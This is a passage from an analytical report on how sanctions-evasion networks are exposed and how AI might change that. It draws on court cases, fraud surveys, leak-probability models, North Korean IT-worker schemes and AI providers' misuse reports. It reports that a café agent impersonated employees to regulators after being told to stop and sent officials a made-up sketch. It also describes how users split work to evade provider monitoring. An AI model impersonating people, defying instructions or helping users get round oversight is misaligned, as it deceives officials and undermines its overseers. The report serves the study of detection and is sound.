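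The factory is the clue that software could do least to hide. Krzyzaniak describes an 80,000-square-metre plant, visible on satellite images, that Lee's company Sinotech Dalian runs on the outskirts of Dalian. The plant makes isostatic graphite, a dense, heat-resistant material for rocket nozzles and missile nose tips. Making it requires a special kind of press. A network that only bought and resold goods would be easier to move, but its customers would still be hard to change. The US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Covert Iranian UAV Procurement Network* names six front companies in Hong Kong and mainland China that bought drone parts for an Iranian firm already under sanctions. The Treasury had previously sanctioned another group of Hong Kong companies.

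### Two payments to an unknown company

The prosecution of one of Lee's associates shows how a new company can be used to evade sanctions. An indictment in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (2023), accuses Qiao, an employee of Sinotech Dalian, of arranging to supply isostatic graphite to Iran between March 2019 and September 2022. Sinotech Dalian had been on the American sanctions list since 2014, so Qiao allegedly had the money sent to a front company, Lexing International Trade. Two payments went from a New York bank account to Lexing's account in China, $6,255 in September 2020 and $8,840 a year later.

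According to Krzyzaniak, nobody had publicly identified Lexing as part of the network before the indictment. Liu had traced several of Lee's companies by searching registers and court files, but a front company with new details could apparently go unnoticed for years. The network created these details without AI, and the case supports the idea that new details defeat searches of public records.

The indictment does not explain how investigators connected Lexing with Sinotech Dalian, but its wording hints that the buyer may have been an undercover agent. It refers to a "purported" Iranian entity and says that Qiao "believed" the graphite was going to Iran. Cheng (2024), in *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*, says the customer was undoubtedly the Revolutionary Guards, the state's Aerospace Industries Organization, or both. The indictment's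 cautious wording makes it hard to be that confident that the Iranian customer was real.

If the buyer did work for the investigators, Lexing was exposed because it told a customer where to send the money, which every seller has to do. An AI system in Qiao's position would have had to do the same. It could have used a different company for each customer, but each company would have needed a bank willing to open an account for it. Without Qiao, though, investigators would have lost the most obvious connection between Lexing and the factory. They might then have had to start from the graphite, if it ever arrived, and work out who could have made it.

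A network can avoid the expense of setting up a new company by posing as an existing one. NTD's *Treasury Blacklists Iranian National Who Used Fake US Company IDs* reports on an Iranian network that allegedly posed as American businesses to buy encryption equipment and other technology from American vendors. A real company has a history, an address and directors with no connection to Iran, so a search for shared identifiers would find nothing wrong. A vendor might discover the impersonation by calling the real company on a number it had looked up independently.

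### What a map of the network can do

Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, extended this kind of tracing to a whole country's operations in *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*. They applied content analysis, a systematic way of extracting data from text, to 12 years of the UN panel's reports and other sources to map who was connected with whom. They then used network analysis to rank people, organizations, ships and aircraft by how much their removal might have disrupted the network, and compared these rankings with sanctions lists.

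The map covered activities in close to 140 countries. Authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in transport and procurement, and Mallory and colleagues estimate that they may have needed to sanction almost 100 more entities to have the desired effect. The map includes only what the panel and the other sources had noticed, so a company like Lexing would be missing until somebody connected it to the network. The network was also run by people. Arnold argues that removing key members would achieve much less against AI agents, because the operator could replace each one with a copy. Mallory and colleagues also recommend that governments seize smugglers' vessels more often and auction them. This would hurt an AI-run network as much as any other, because the operator could not copy a ship.

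Arnold, in RUSI's *How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea*, describes a database of nearly 6,000 people, companies, vessels and events from the panel's reports. Fewer than 5% of the people, companies and vessels were on the UN's sanctions list. This had little to do with a lack of clues. The panel had often submitted detailed evidence, but Russia and China frequently opposed new listings. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, so the panel, which had traced the Koti, no longer exists.

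Lee's network has survived even more attention. By 2014 he faced federal charges as well as the New York ones, and the US State Department was offering $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Circumstantial evidence in a German documentary suggests he may have been in a Chinese prison since 2019. His younger brother, though, owned 76% of Sinotech Dalian, and Krzyzaniak concluded in 2023 that the factory was probably still working. Arnold warns that AI agents could keep a network going after its human leaders are gone, but Lee's family business seems to have already done this without AI.

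The Koti was easier to stop because a government that wanted to act could reach it. South Korea impounded the tanker in 2017, and according to OpenSanctions it was sent for scrap in 2020.

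## Surveys and probability models of how secrets come out

Case histories cover only networks that were caught. If careless networks are easier to catch, these histories make networks in general look more careless than they are. Official secrecy distorts the record further. An agency that describes a forged invoice but hides an intercepted message overstates the role of paperwork, and one that hides its informants understates the role of defection.

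A count of export-control or sanctions cases by the source of the first lead would help, but any published count is hard to find. Guidance on the website of Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, describes some possible sources, though not how common each one is. Officials may find a product in a forbidden country and ask its maker for the paperwork. One side in a commercial lawsuit may threaten to report the other's export violations, then do so if it fails to get a settlement. Both could happen to an AI-run network, since officials can still find its goods and its trading partners can still feel cheated.

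### Who reports fraud

The nearest substitute for such a count comes from ordinary fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people cheated the organizations they worked for. ACFE members had investigated the cases. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, and customers, suppliers and other outsiders gave 34%. Multiplying these shares suggests that employees' tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds and outsiders' tips about 15%.

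Confessions exposed only about 1% of the frauds, so most of the people who gave tips were probably bystanders who had noticed something, rather than accomplices who had changed sides. According to ACFE, 84% of the fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. Software has no personal spending that could raise suspicion.

The survey also found that the typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, whether one person, two people or a larger group had committed it. This casts doubt on the idea that every extra accomplice makes a scheme easier to discover. Accomplices may help one another get round controls, which would offset the risk that one of them talks. Alternatively, bystanders may detect most frauds, and a fraud with one perpetrator can have as many bystanders as a fraud with five. In either case, a network that replaced its accomplices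 with software might gain less secrecy than expected.

The 43% figure does not carry over directly to procurement. An employer wants to know who is robbing it and may run a hotline to find out, whereas the missile workshop wants its spindle and has no reason to invite reports about how it was obtained. The closest equivalent of the employee who reports a fraud is a salesperson or bank clerk who becomes suspicious of a customer, usually with much less information. Even in the survey, audits might later have found some of the frauds that tips exposed. The survey fits better where a company's own AI agents buy controlled equipment that nobody asked for, because the company is then the victim and its staff can see the accounts.

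Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization at fault, and at least 90% understood the general nature and scale of what it was doing. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, often mixed with others, and at least a third had a grudge.

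Beri and Baker warn that their sample is small and includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for tips about financial misconduct, found that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders, a lower share than in their sample. The organizations in Beri and Baker's sample were also very different from a smuggling ring. The median one had about 38,000 staff, most of whom had presumably expected to do lawful work, whereas the purchasing officer's cousin knew from the start what he was joining.

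The whistleblowers' knowledge matters as much as where they worked. An AI-run network might have nobody who understands the whole scheme, only a warehouse worker who has changed some labels and a director who signs whatever documents arrive. Neither could explain it as Urs Tinner could, but a small piece of information can be enough to start an investigation, as the false end-use statement was in the Harbour Tools example.

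### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows how much the number of participants might matter. Suppose that each of N participants has the same chance, p, of exposing the network in any one year, and that nobody's decision affects anybody else's. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. For the secret to last t years, all N people have to stay silent in every one of them, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(Nt). The chance of exposure within t years is therefore:

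1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If p is 2%, a value chosen for illustration, twenty people over five years have 100 chances to talk, one per person per year, and the chance of exposure is about 87%. Three people have 15 chances, and the chance of exposure is about 26%. On these invented numbers, a network of twenty people would probably be exposed within five years, but it would probably stay secret if software did seventeen of the twenty jobs.

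Real participants differ, and they influence one another. The three Tinners all came to work for the CIA, so they count as closer to one chance of exposure than three. Karl Lee's relatives may each have had a p far below 2%, while a forwarder's clerk facing charges over another shipment would have a p far above 2%. Replacing a loyal relative with software would therefore protect a network much less than replacing the clerk would.

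### Grimes's estimate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real secrets. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would involve too many people to stay hidden. His model assumes that the conspirators try to keep the secret and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose it. It leaves out discoveries by outsiders. If L is the chance of exposure within t years and the number of conspirators stays constant, then:

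L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The model's yearly rate of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. For small groups, the result is close to that of the simpler formula. With p at 2%, the model gives an 81% chance of exposure within five years for twenty people and 25% for three.

Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. With 30,000 people and six years, p is about 4 in a million per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure from 6,700 people and 25 years. A scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people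 and six years, gives about 245 in a million.

Even the highest of these figures is about 80 times smaller than 2%. Under the simpler formula, twenty people would have a 2.4% chance of exposure over five years at the highest figure and a 0.04% chance at the lowest. If such figures held for procurement, participants would hardly ever expose a small network, and the network would gain almost nothing by replacing them with software.

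But Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favoured the conspirators. For PRISM he counted the entire NSA staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. In the FBI case he counted all 500 forensic staff because the problems were widespread, but only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises p to about 0.44%, and the chance that a secret kept by twenty people is exposed within five years rises from 2.4% to about 35%. Whether insiders appear to be a negligible or a serious danger to a network therefore depends on a debatable choice about whom to count.

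*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) objects that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so estimates of p based on exposed secrets may be too high. Grimes concedes this but thinks his cautiously high headcounts more than make up for it. Hagen replies that an institution's size is almost no help in estimating how many people inside it know a secret. Counting only exposed secrets raises the estimate of p, while overcounting the people involved lowers it, and three very different cases cannot show which error is larger.

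Hagen also discusses an objection by another critic, Dentith, that no conspirator exposed any of the three secrets. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed misconduct at the FBI laboratory in which he had taken no part. Hagen points out in Grimes's defence that the people who spoke up worked inside the institutions. This fits the fraud survey, in which bystanders also seem to have done much of the reporting. A network that replaced its conspirators with software could still be reported by any uninvolved employees it had.

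The assumption that one leak is enough looks weakest. Before Snowden, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had already disclosed parts of the surveillance, with little effect. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and rewarded only 47 people. In procurement, governments knew about Khan for almost thirty years before they closed his network. Hagen notes that a secret may also need to last only a short time. A buyer who wants one spindle needs secrecy only until it arrives. The models therefore estimate when information gets out, which may be long before anyone acts on it or too late to stop the delivery.

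Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* relays a charge that a basic mathematical error at the start throws off Grimes's entire model. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) acknowledged that his general equation was wrong when the number of conspirators changes over time. In the original version, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible, because a secret that is out stays out. The results for a constant number of people still stand. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used the corrected equation but took p from his earlier best case for conspirators, so the paper adds no new evidence about how often people talk.

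### Errors in a thousand filings

The same arithmetic applies to documents. If each of M filings has a chance e of containing an error that investigators could trace, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − (1 − e)^M. With an illustrative e of 0.1%, a thousand filings give a chance of about 63%. Software that made a tenth as many errors would cut this to about 10%, but ten times as many filings would bring it back to about 63%. Growth could also cancel such a gain for details shared between front companies.

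Investigators also have to find the error. If they checked only one in ten of the original thousand filings, their chance of finding a traceable error would be about 10% instead of 63%. The fraud survey suggests that false documents often go unnoticed at first. Fraudsters had created false physical documents in 39% of the cases, but document examination exposed only 5% of them. Audits and management reviews exposed many more, but these often involve reading documents too.

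All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is less likely with software than with people. One clerk may mistype a date while another copies the wrong address, but copies of the same AI model, given similar instructions, may all make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a habit, such as an odd way of writing Emirati addresses, that leaves a traceable error in 1% of its filings. On average, each filing still has a 0.1% chance of a traceable error. But the chance that a thousand filings contain at least one is about 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that the model doesn't have the habit.

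When it does, about ten of the thousand filings will contain the mark, and an investigator who notices it in one can search for the others. The mark would link the companies as the shared telephone number linked Harbour Tools and Eastgate Bearings. If the copies share their mistakes, a network would be less likely to make any, but one discovery could expose far more of it. Trials have measured how often AI agents make mistakes, but an average error rate doesn't show whether the copies fail separately or together.

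Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes a similar problem in military systems. If one developer's AI designed most of these systems in a hurry, it might reuse the same software, and a few vulnerabilities could then compromise the majority of them.

### Replacing people who could refuse

Forethought focuses mainly on the people AI would replace. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. They can refuse an illegal order or report it, so anyone planning a coup has to win enough of them over. If AI systems could do their jobs and were loyal to one person, that person would not need their support. Building a private army today is slow and involves so many people that it is almost impossible to hide. AI that could design and manufacture weapons without human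 help would make it much easier to build one in secret.

The argument holds only if AI can do the work, including physical work, and obeys. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the first condition required AI far more advanced than existed at the time. It doesn't assume obedience either, and recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. A model that refused to write a false end-use statement would restore some of the check that the cousin's conscience once provided. But copies of one model would probably tend to respond the same way, so twenty copies would not give twenty separate chances of a refusal.

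The argument applies well inside a procurement network. The cousin spent most of his time on messages, documents and payments, and prosecutors say Miller and Qiao did too. Giving these jobs to software would remove people who could refuse an order or become useful witnesses. Investigators would lose less where the insiders were unlikely to talk anyway, as with Lee's family.

The argument applies much less well to the outsiders a network buys from. A head of state can replace his own soldiers, but a front company can't replace the manufacturer's salesperson or the bank's compliance officer, because they work for somebody else. They can also turn down an order because it seems odd, without knowing anything about the plot. Their employers may hand such checks to AI, but the employers would control that AI, not the buyer. The network could do without sellers only by making the goods itself, and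 if it could make its own precision spindles, for example, it would have no reason to smuggle them.

Soldiers who surround a parliament usually know they are taking part in a coup, but an outsider such as a forwarder's clerk may have no idea that a crate is going to a missile workshop. Once the insiders are gone, the remaining check depends on outsiders who must first notice that something is wrong.

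The model can include these outsiders. Suppose a network has 200 encounters with outsiders a year for five years, and each encounter has a small chance of leading to exposure. Each participant still has a 2% chance per year of leading to exposure. The table gives the chance of exposure within five years. All the inputs are again invented.

| Chance of exposure per outside encounter | Twenty participants | Three participants |
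|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 26% |
| 0.02% | 89% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% |

Cutting the number of participants from twenty to three protects the network a great deal if one encounter in 5,000 leads to exposure, but hardly helps if one in 500 does. The risk also depends on how many people the network approaches. An AI buyer with 2,000 encounters a year at the lower rate would run the same risk as one with 200 at the higher rate.

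Outsiders gave about a third of the tips in the fraud survey, but some of those customers and suppliers may have lost money themselves. A manufacturer that has been paid in full has less reason to complain. Governments could reward such people for reporting. Beri and Baker recommend giving whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, as the SEC does with awards of 10% to 30%, and suggest that special visas for informants abroad could help uncover export violations. To work against an AI-run network, these offers would have to reach people like the forwarder's clerk, who may not realize that they know anything worth reporting.

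## Field observation: how sanctions evaders already use AI, and what still exposes them

Some sanctions evaders already use AI, so there is field evidence on how well it protects them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI that helps with single tasks, such as writing letters or altering photographs.

### Arnold's argument

Arnold makes the fullest case that AI will make evaders harder to catch. He argues that AI could remove many of the paperwork errors and shared details that investigators look for, design ownership chains that match no known pattern, and do both on a far larger scale. In an earlier commentary for RUSI, Arnold noted that Ocean Maritime Management, one of North Korea's largest evasion networks, consisted of dozens of shell companies. He thought AI could create hundreds or even thousands of such networks.

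Arnold also expects arrests to achieve less. For over two decades, analysts have advised governments to identify the key people in a network and stop them. This can work because criminal groups depend on trust, which takes time to build, so a drug-trafficking network may need months to replace a key member. An AI-run network would replace a lost agent with a copy at once, and if police arrested the operator, the agents might carry on with plans prepared in advance. So if Arnold is right, investigators would find fewer networks and do less damage to the ones they found.

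He did the research between June and November 2025, with funding from the US State Department. He interviewed AI experts, spoke informally with people at intergovernmental organizations and similar bodies, and read official reports and earlier studies. This is a reasonable way to find out what AI might do for evaders, but it can't show how many errors AI has prevented or how many networks it has hidden.

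Arnold observed mostly AI-assisted evasion. North Korean IT workers have used AI to write job applications and to disguise their faces in live interviews. Some of his other examples come from ordinary crime. In early 2024, fraudsters used an AI-generated video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them nearly $27 million.

AI-enabled evasion, in which AI runs a whole scheme, is a forecast. Arnold describes how agents could manage the finances of shell companies or pick the customs description least likely to attract attention, but he gives no case in which they have done so. He writes in his summary that states seeking weapons of mass destruction "are beginning to use" AI to probe screening systems for weaknesses, but his chapter on this describes only what such an AI system could feasibly do.

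He is also bolder about people in the summary, where he writes that AI agents are making strategies aimed at a network's human members "increasingly obsolete". Yet in his introduction he says that evaders will still need third-party intermediaries, and later that their schemes often need unwitting participants, whom AI will probably help them recruit. These statements are consistent if AI replaces the people who run a network but not the outsiders who help it. Arresting people would then still be useful, but investigators would have to target the forwarder or the director who signs the papers instead of the organizer.

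### North Korea's remote IT workers

The best-observed users of AI among sanctions evaders are North Koreans who take remote programming jobs under false names and send their wages to the state. In 2017 the UN Security Council told governments to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The pandemic then cut off much of the remaining income from workers abroad, and North Korea moved thousands of IT workers into remote jobs. Most of them live in China, Russia and Southeast Asia. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that the scheme earns $800 million a year.

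The workers commit fraud to earn money, not to buy controlled goods, so their experience bears on procurement only by analogy. Like a front company, they need a false identity, a consistent cover story, a bank account and helpers abroad. But an employer may deal with them every day for months, while a manufacturer may exchange only a few emails with a buyer. They also advertise themselves on public websites, where researchers can look for them. Both differences probably make them easier to catch than a procurement network. However, they deliver their work over the internet, so they don't have to get goods through customs.

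North Korean IT workers use AI at almost every stage of their contracting scams. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) describes tools that collect the messages of many invented people, or personas, on one screen, translate and summarize them, and write and critique CVs. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* follows several groups that used at least 22 personas. One group applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. The operators set up a separate ChatGPT assistant for each persona, which kept the persona's life story consistent from one interview to the next.

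During video interviews, software transcribed the questions, and the operators pasted them into ChatGPT and read out the answers. Other workers used AI to change their faces on screen. In September 2024, British guidance listed a refusal to appear on video as a possible warning sign. By January 2025, the FBI was warning about face-swapping, which was already making that sign less useful.

Poor English is also becoming a weaker clue. In July 2026, the United States and ten allies issued the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It lists clumsy machine translation as a warning sign, but adds that language models can help North Koreans write convincing profiles.

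AI has removed some small mistakes, much as Arnold predicts, but it has also introduced new ones. Recorded Future's recordings show operators repeating ChatGPT's answers word for word even when the answers were wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* describes a man who applied to the security firm Nisos in June 2025 with a CV that copied the job advertisement almost exactly and listed tools that did not exist when he claimed to have used them. A better model or a more careful user could have avoided these mistakes.

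### What gave the workers away

Nisos' *Likely DPRK Network Backstops on GitHub, Targets Companies Globally* describes six personas who claimed to be Vietnamese, Japanese or Singaporean. Their email addresses often contained the same numbers, such as 116, and the word "dev". Somebody had pasted a worker's face onto stock photographs to show him with colleagues. The personas also shared accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code.

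Software could easily have varied the email addresses. Better pictures have helped less than one might expect. Nisos found that workers began using AI in 2024 to combine their faces with stock photographs, which they had previously done by simpler means, but it still traced one of the AI-made pictures to its source advertisement. A system that generated the whole picture would leave no original to find.

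Sharing GitHub accounts is harder to avoid. An experienced programmer is expected to have an account with years of work in it, so the network gave its new personas accounts that earlier personas had used. AI can write the code quickly, but a new account still looks new. A front company has a similar problem if a supplier or bank wants to see several years of trading.

One shared detail can expose many personas. Group-IB, another security firm, started with a single email address published by the code-hosting company GitLab and traced it to a GitHub account, then to a wider set of overlapping personas. The same kind of search linked Harbour Tools to the other front companies, but Group-IB did it as a private firm with public data.

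Investigators have also traced the workers' internet connections. Kudelski Security's *DPRK Fake IT Workers* (2026) used data that malware had stolen from infected computers, including some of the workers' own, to map parts of their internal networks. It linked one part to Ryonbong, a sanctioned North Korean company with ties to the defence sector. It also found that a North Korean hacking team was still using an internet address that researchers had tied to it more than five years earlier. An AI system could change addresses more often, but its computers could also be infected.

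GitLab had an even closer view because North Korean teams kept projects on its servers. One team had built a system that collected photographs, produced new faces, made false passports and opened accounts. In September 2024 the team accidentally uploaded a copy of its database, which listed 135 invented identities. Parts of the database were encrypted, but the team had left the key in code it also stored with GitLab.

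Automation had made these identities easy to produce, but it had also put them all in one place, so one mistake exposed all 135. The database also showed that the identities often failed verification, passing just over 40% of their checks.

Another worker used AI services to turn photographs of himself into professional portraits, then uploaded the originals to GitLab. The files contained the coordinates of a place in central Moscow. In both cases, a person using sophisticated tools made an ordinary file-handling mistake. Trials are needed to find out whether AI agents would handle files more carefully.

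The mistakes exposed these workers, but often only after employers had paid them. Recorded Future judged it highly likely that the operators it followed had jobs at ten or more organizations. GitLab found the accounts of a small team that had reported earning $1.64 million between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2025.

### The people who host the laptops

An American employer usually sends a new remote worker a company laptop and expects it to connect from the United States. A worker in China therefore needs someone at an American address to receive the laptop, keep it running and install remote-access software. A home or office with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

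Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. A 2023 raid found 90 laptops there, organized to show which worker each belonged to, according to Fortune (2025). The scheme she joined sought jobs at 309 American companies, and Arnold reports that the workers got them. It brought in $17.1 million. Chapman said she had helped the North Koreans unwittingly, but she pleaded guilty in February 2025. That July a court sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Another American host, Kejia Wang, knew that the workers were North Korean, according to court filings described in DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats*.

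Even a host who doesn't know who the workers are, or a courier or visitor, can see something odd because laptops keep arriving for people who never collect them. Each employer sees only its own laptop, but employers who compared where they had shipped laptops could discover that their new staff all seemed to live at the same address.

Chapman's case tests Arnold's claim about replaceable agents. AI could write a worker's applications and answer interview questions, but it could not sign for a parcel in Arizona, and the network could not replace Chapman with a copy when she was arrested. A network can still replace people, though more slowly than software. The governments' alert was still describing laptop farms three years after the raid, so the wider scheme had survived and North Korea had evidently found other hosts.

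In GitLab's records, the manager of the small team had seven workers under him and listed two to four outside contacts for each team member. Some of these contacts may have been victims of identity theft, but GitLab thinks the list almost certainly included active helpers. The team may therefore have had more helpers than workers.

AI does not seem to have reduced this need so far. According to the alert, the workers are using AI more and also relying more on other people to open accounts, attend interviews and even meet clients in person. One likely reason is that employers who no longer trust video calls ask for stronger proof. The alert recommends in-person interviews.

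Similar arrangements exist in ordinary fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese company whose dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The company still hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, for live video calls and other tasks the AI could not do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could see this because the company used Claude.

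Networks can, however, limit what their helpers know. The worker in Moscow accepted hosts who would look after a laptop but not lend their names or join meetings. He told them he was a Chinese national with visa problems. Hosts who believed this could tell investigators where the laptop was and who had paid them, but not whom they were really working for.

### What an AI company can see

Most people use advanced AI models over the internet. The model runs on the provider's computers, so every instruction, document and answer passes through them. If the provider keeps and examines this material, it can see what an insider would see, including drafts, internal reports and the reasons behind them, whereas a bank sees only the finished invoice.

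Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) shows how much sanctions evaders can reveal when they use AI. North Korean IT workers asked Claude to write their code, explain their colleagues' messages and draft their replies. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. Anthropic concluded that they could not do basic technical work or communicate professionally without help. The governments' alert says that many North Korean workers are highly skilled. Both may be true, because an AI company mainly sees the people who need its product.

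Anthropic first found these workers' accounts through public reports, then identified more with information that other organizations shared privately. It could see how Claude was used, but it needed this outside information to know which accounts to examine. In another case, a North Korean hacking group opened four accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before anyone had typed a request. The group had used internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already published. Shared identifiers can thus expose a network's AI accounts as well as its companies.

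Anthropic's 2026 report describes a real procurement case. Someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude while seeking goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German-made magnetometers, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Claude helped this person find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and write to suppliers in three languages without naming the real end users. Together with software that controlled a web browser, it also collected prices and merged spreadsheets, which a clerk would otherwise have done.

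This is still AI-assisted evasion, because the manager chose the goods and reported to a director. But it suggests that AI will probably take over tasks like the cousin's enquiries and accounts first.

Anthropic notes that each of the manager's requests looked "individually mundane". A supplier who received one of the emails might have seen nothing wrong, apart from a request to deliver to Russia. The briefings for the director, by contrast, openly stated that the purpose was to get round European trade controls, and described how the goods would travel through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". No supplier would have seen those briefings, but they were in the provider's records.

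The manager could have avoided this lapse by keeping the briefings away from Claude, but such secrecy would be harder for an AI-run network. A system that plans a whole purchase needs information about the goods, the recipient and the legal obstacles, all of which would appear in its instructions or its own notes. Two human conspirators can settle the same points in conversation and leave no record. An AI-run network that used a hosted model might therefore be more exposed than a human one, if somebody checked those instructions and notes.

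### How users get round the provider

Users can hide the purpose of their work by dividing it up. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that developed software for guided weapons and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. The company behind the dating apps gave different jobs to different providers' models. If a procurement network did the same, one provider might see a request for a quotation and another a list of freight prices, and neither would have much reason to worry unless they shared what they had seen.

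Some customers also use services that keep no record of their requests. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform for researchers in countries where Claude is not available used such a service to hide what the researchers were asking. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Banning an account is much like putting Karl Lee's company on a sanctions list, because he too could continue under another name. What the provider learns may be more valuable than the ban if it passes the information to someone who can stop a shipment or make an arrest.

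These cases also come from one company, which chose its most notable and novel ones. Anthropic thinks similar misuse probably occurs with all advanced models, and Recorded Future's recordings show that ChatGPT had such users too. But the published cases can't show what share of evaders any provider catches.

A network can avoid the provider altogether by downloading a model that its developer has published and running it on its own computers. The developer then can't read the network's instructions and documents or cut off its access. Anthropic found an example in a surveillance system built for Mali's state intelligence service. The consultant who designed it had used Claude to write the software, so Anthropic could see the project and ban him. But the finished system used a model on local machines, so the ban did not affect it.

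The Mali case also shows that a network may still use a hosted model while setting up its own. A Chinese user developing software for electronic warfare ran a private model alongside Claude. Investigators may learn the most while a network uses both models, and lose that access once the private model works well enough to replace the hosted one.

After that, investigators would have to learn about the network from the people it wrote to, paid or sent goods to, or get into the computer itself. Kudelski Security's use of data from infected machines shows that they could get into the computer without an informant, but they would need luck unless they already knew which computer they wanted.

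## Trials of AI agents: mistakes, cover stories and reports against their operators

A network that runs its own model can hide its plans from AI companies, but its suppliers, banks and forwarders still read what the model writes to them. How much they notice depends partly on how careful the model is. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, began two relevant public trials, putting one AI agent in charge of a shop and another in charge of a café.

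### A shop and a café

The shop, Andon Market, is a boutique in San Francisco. Its manager is an AI agent called Luna, based on Anthropic's mid-range model Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a New York Times report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Inside Andon Market*. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna also had a company card, a phone, email and access to the shop's cameras.

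Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two full-time workers. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reported early figures of about $15,000 spent on stock and about $2,000 in sales.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The barista is human*, that people still make and serve the coffee. The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. Daily Sabah later put sales at more than $5,700 and reported that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs.

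Mona placed some orders that no experienced café manager would have placed. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

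Mona's dealings with officials are more relevant to procurement. When it applied to the police for a permit, it enclosed a made-up sketch of the street. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees, and did so again after being told to stop.

The sketch resembles a false end-use statement, because the agent was describing a place it had never seen to people who could go and look. The emails had the same weakness as a front company that uses a real firm's name, since either employee could have told the regulators that the emails were not theirs. The operator of a covert network would worry most that Mona repeated the impersonation. He could forbid his agent to use a certain name or address but could not be sure that it would obey.

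However, these trials probably exaggerate how careless a purchasing agent would be. Mona had to work out for itself what a café needs, whereas the missile workshop would tell its agent exactly which spindle to buy. Nobody had asked either agent to be discreet. Newer models are also likely to make fewer such mistakes.

The trials probably exaggerate the agents' independence too. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs speaks of businesses with no human decision-makers, but Andon Labs signed the café's lease and formally employs Luna's two workers, as Fortune (2026) reports. Mona got as far as it did with the police because their permit service did not require BankID, the electronic ID Swedes use for banks and public services. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without people, but Luna asks a human "Board" when a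 tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

### Four days of false identities

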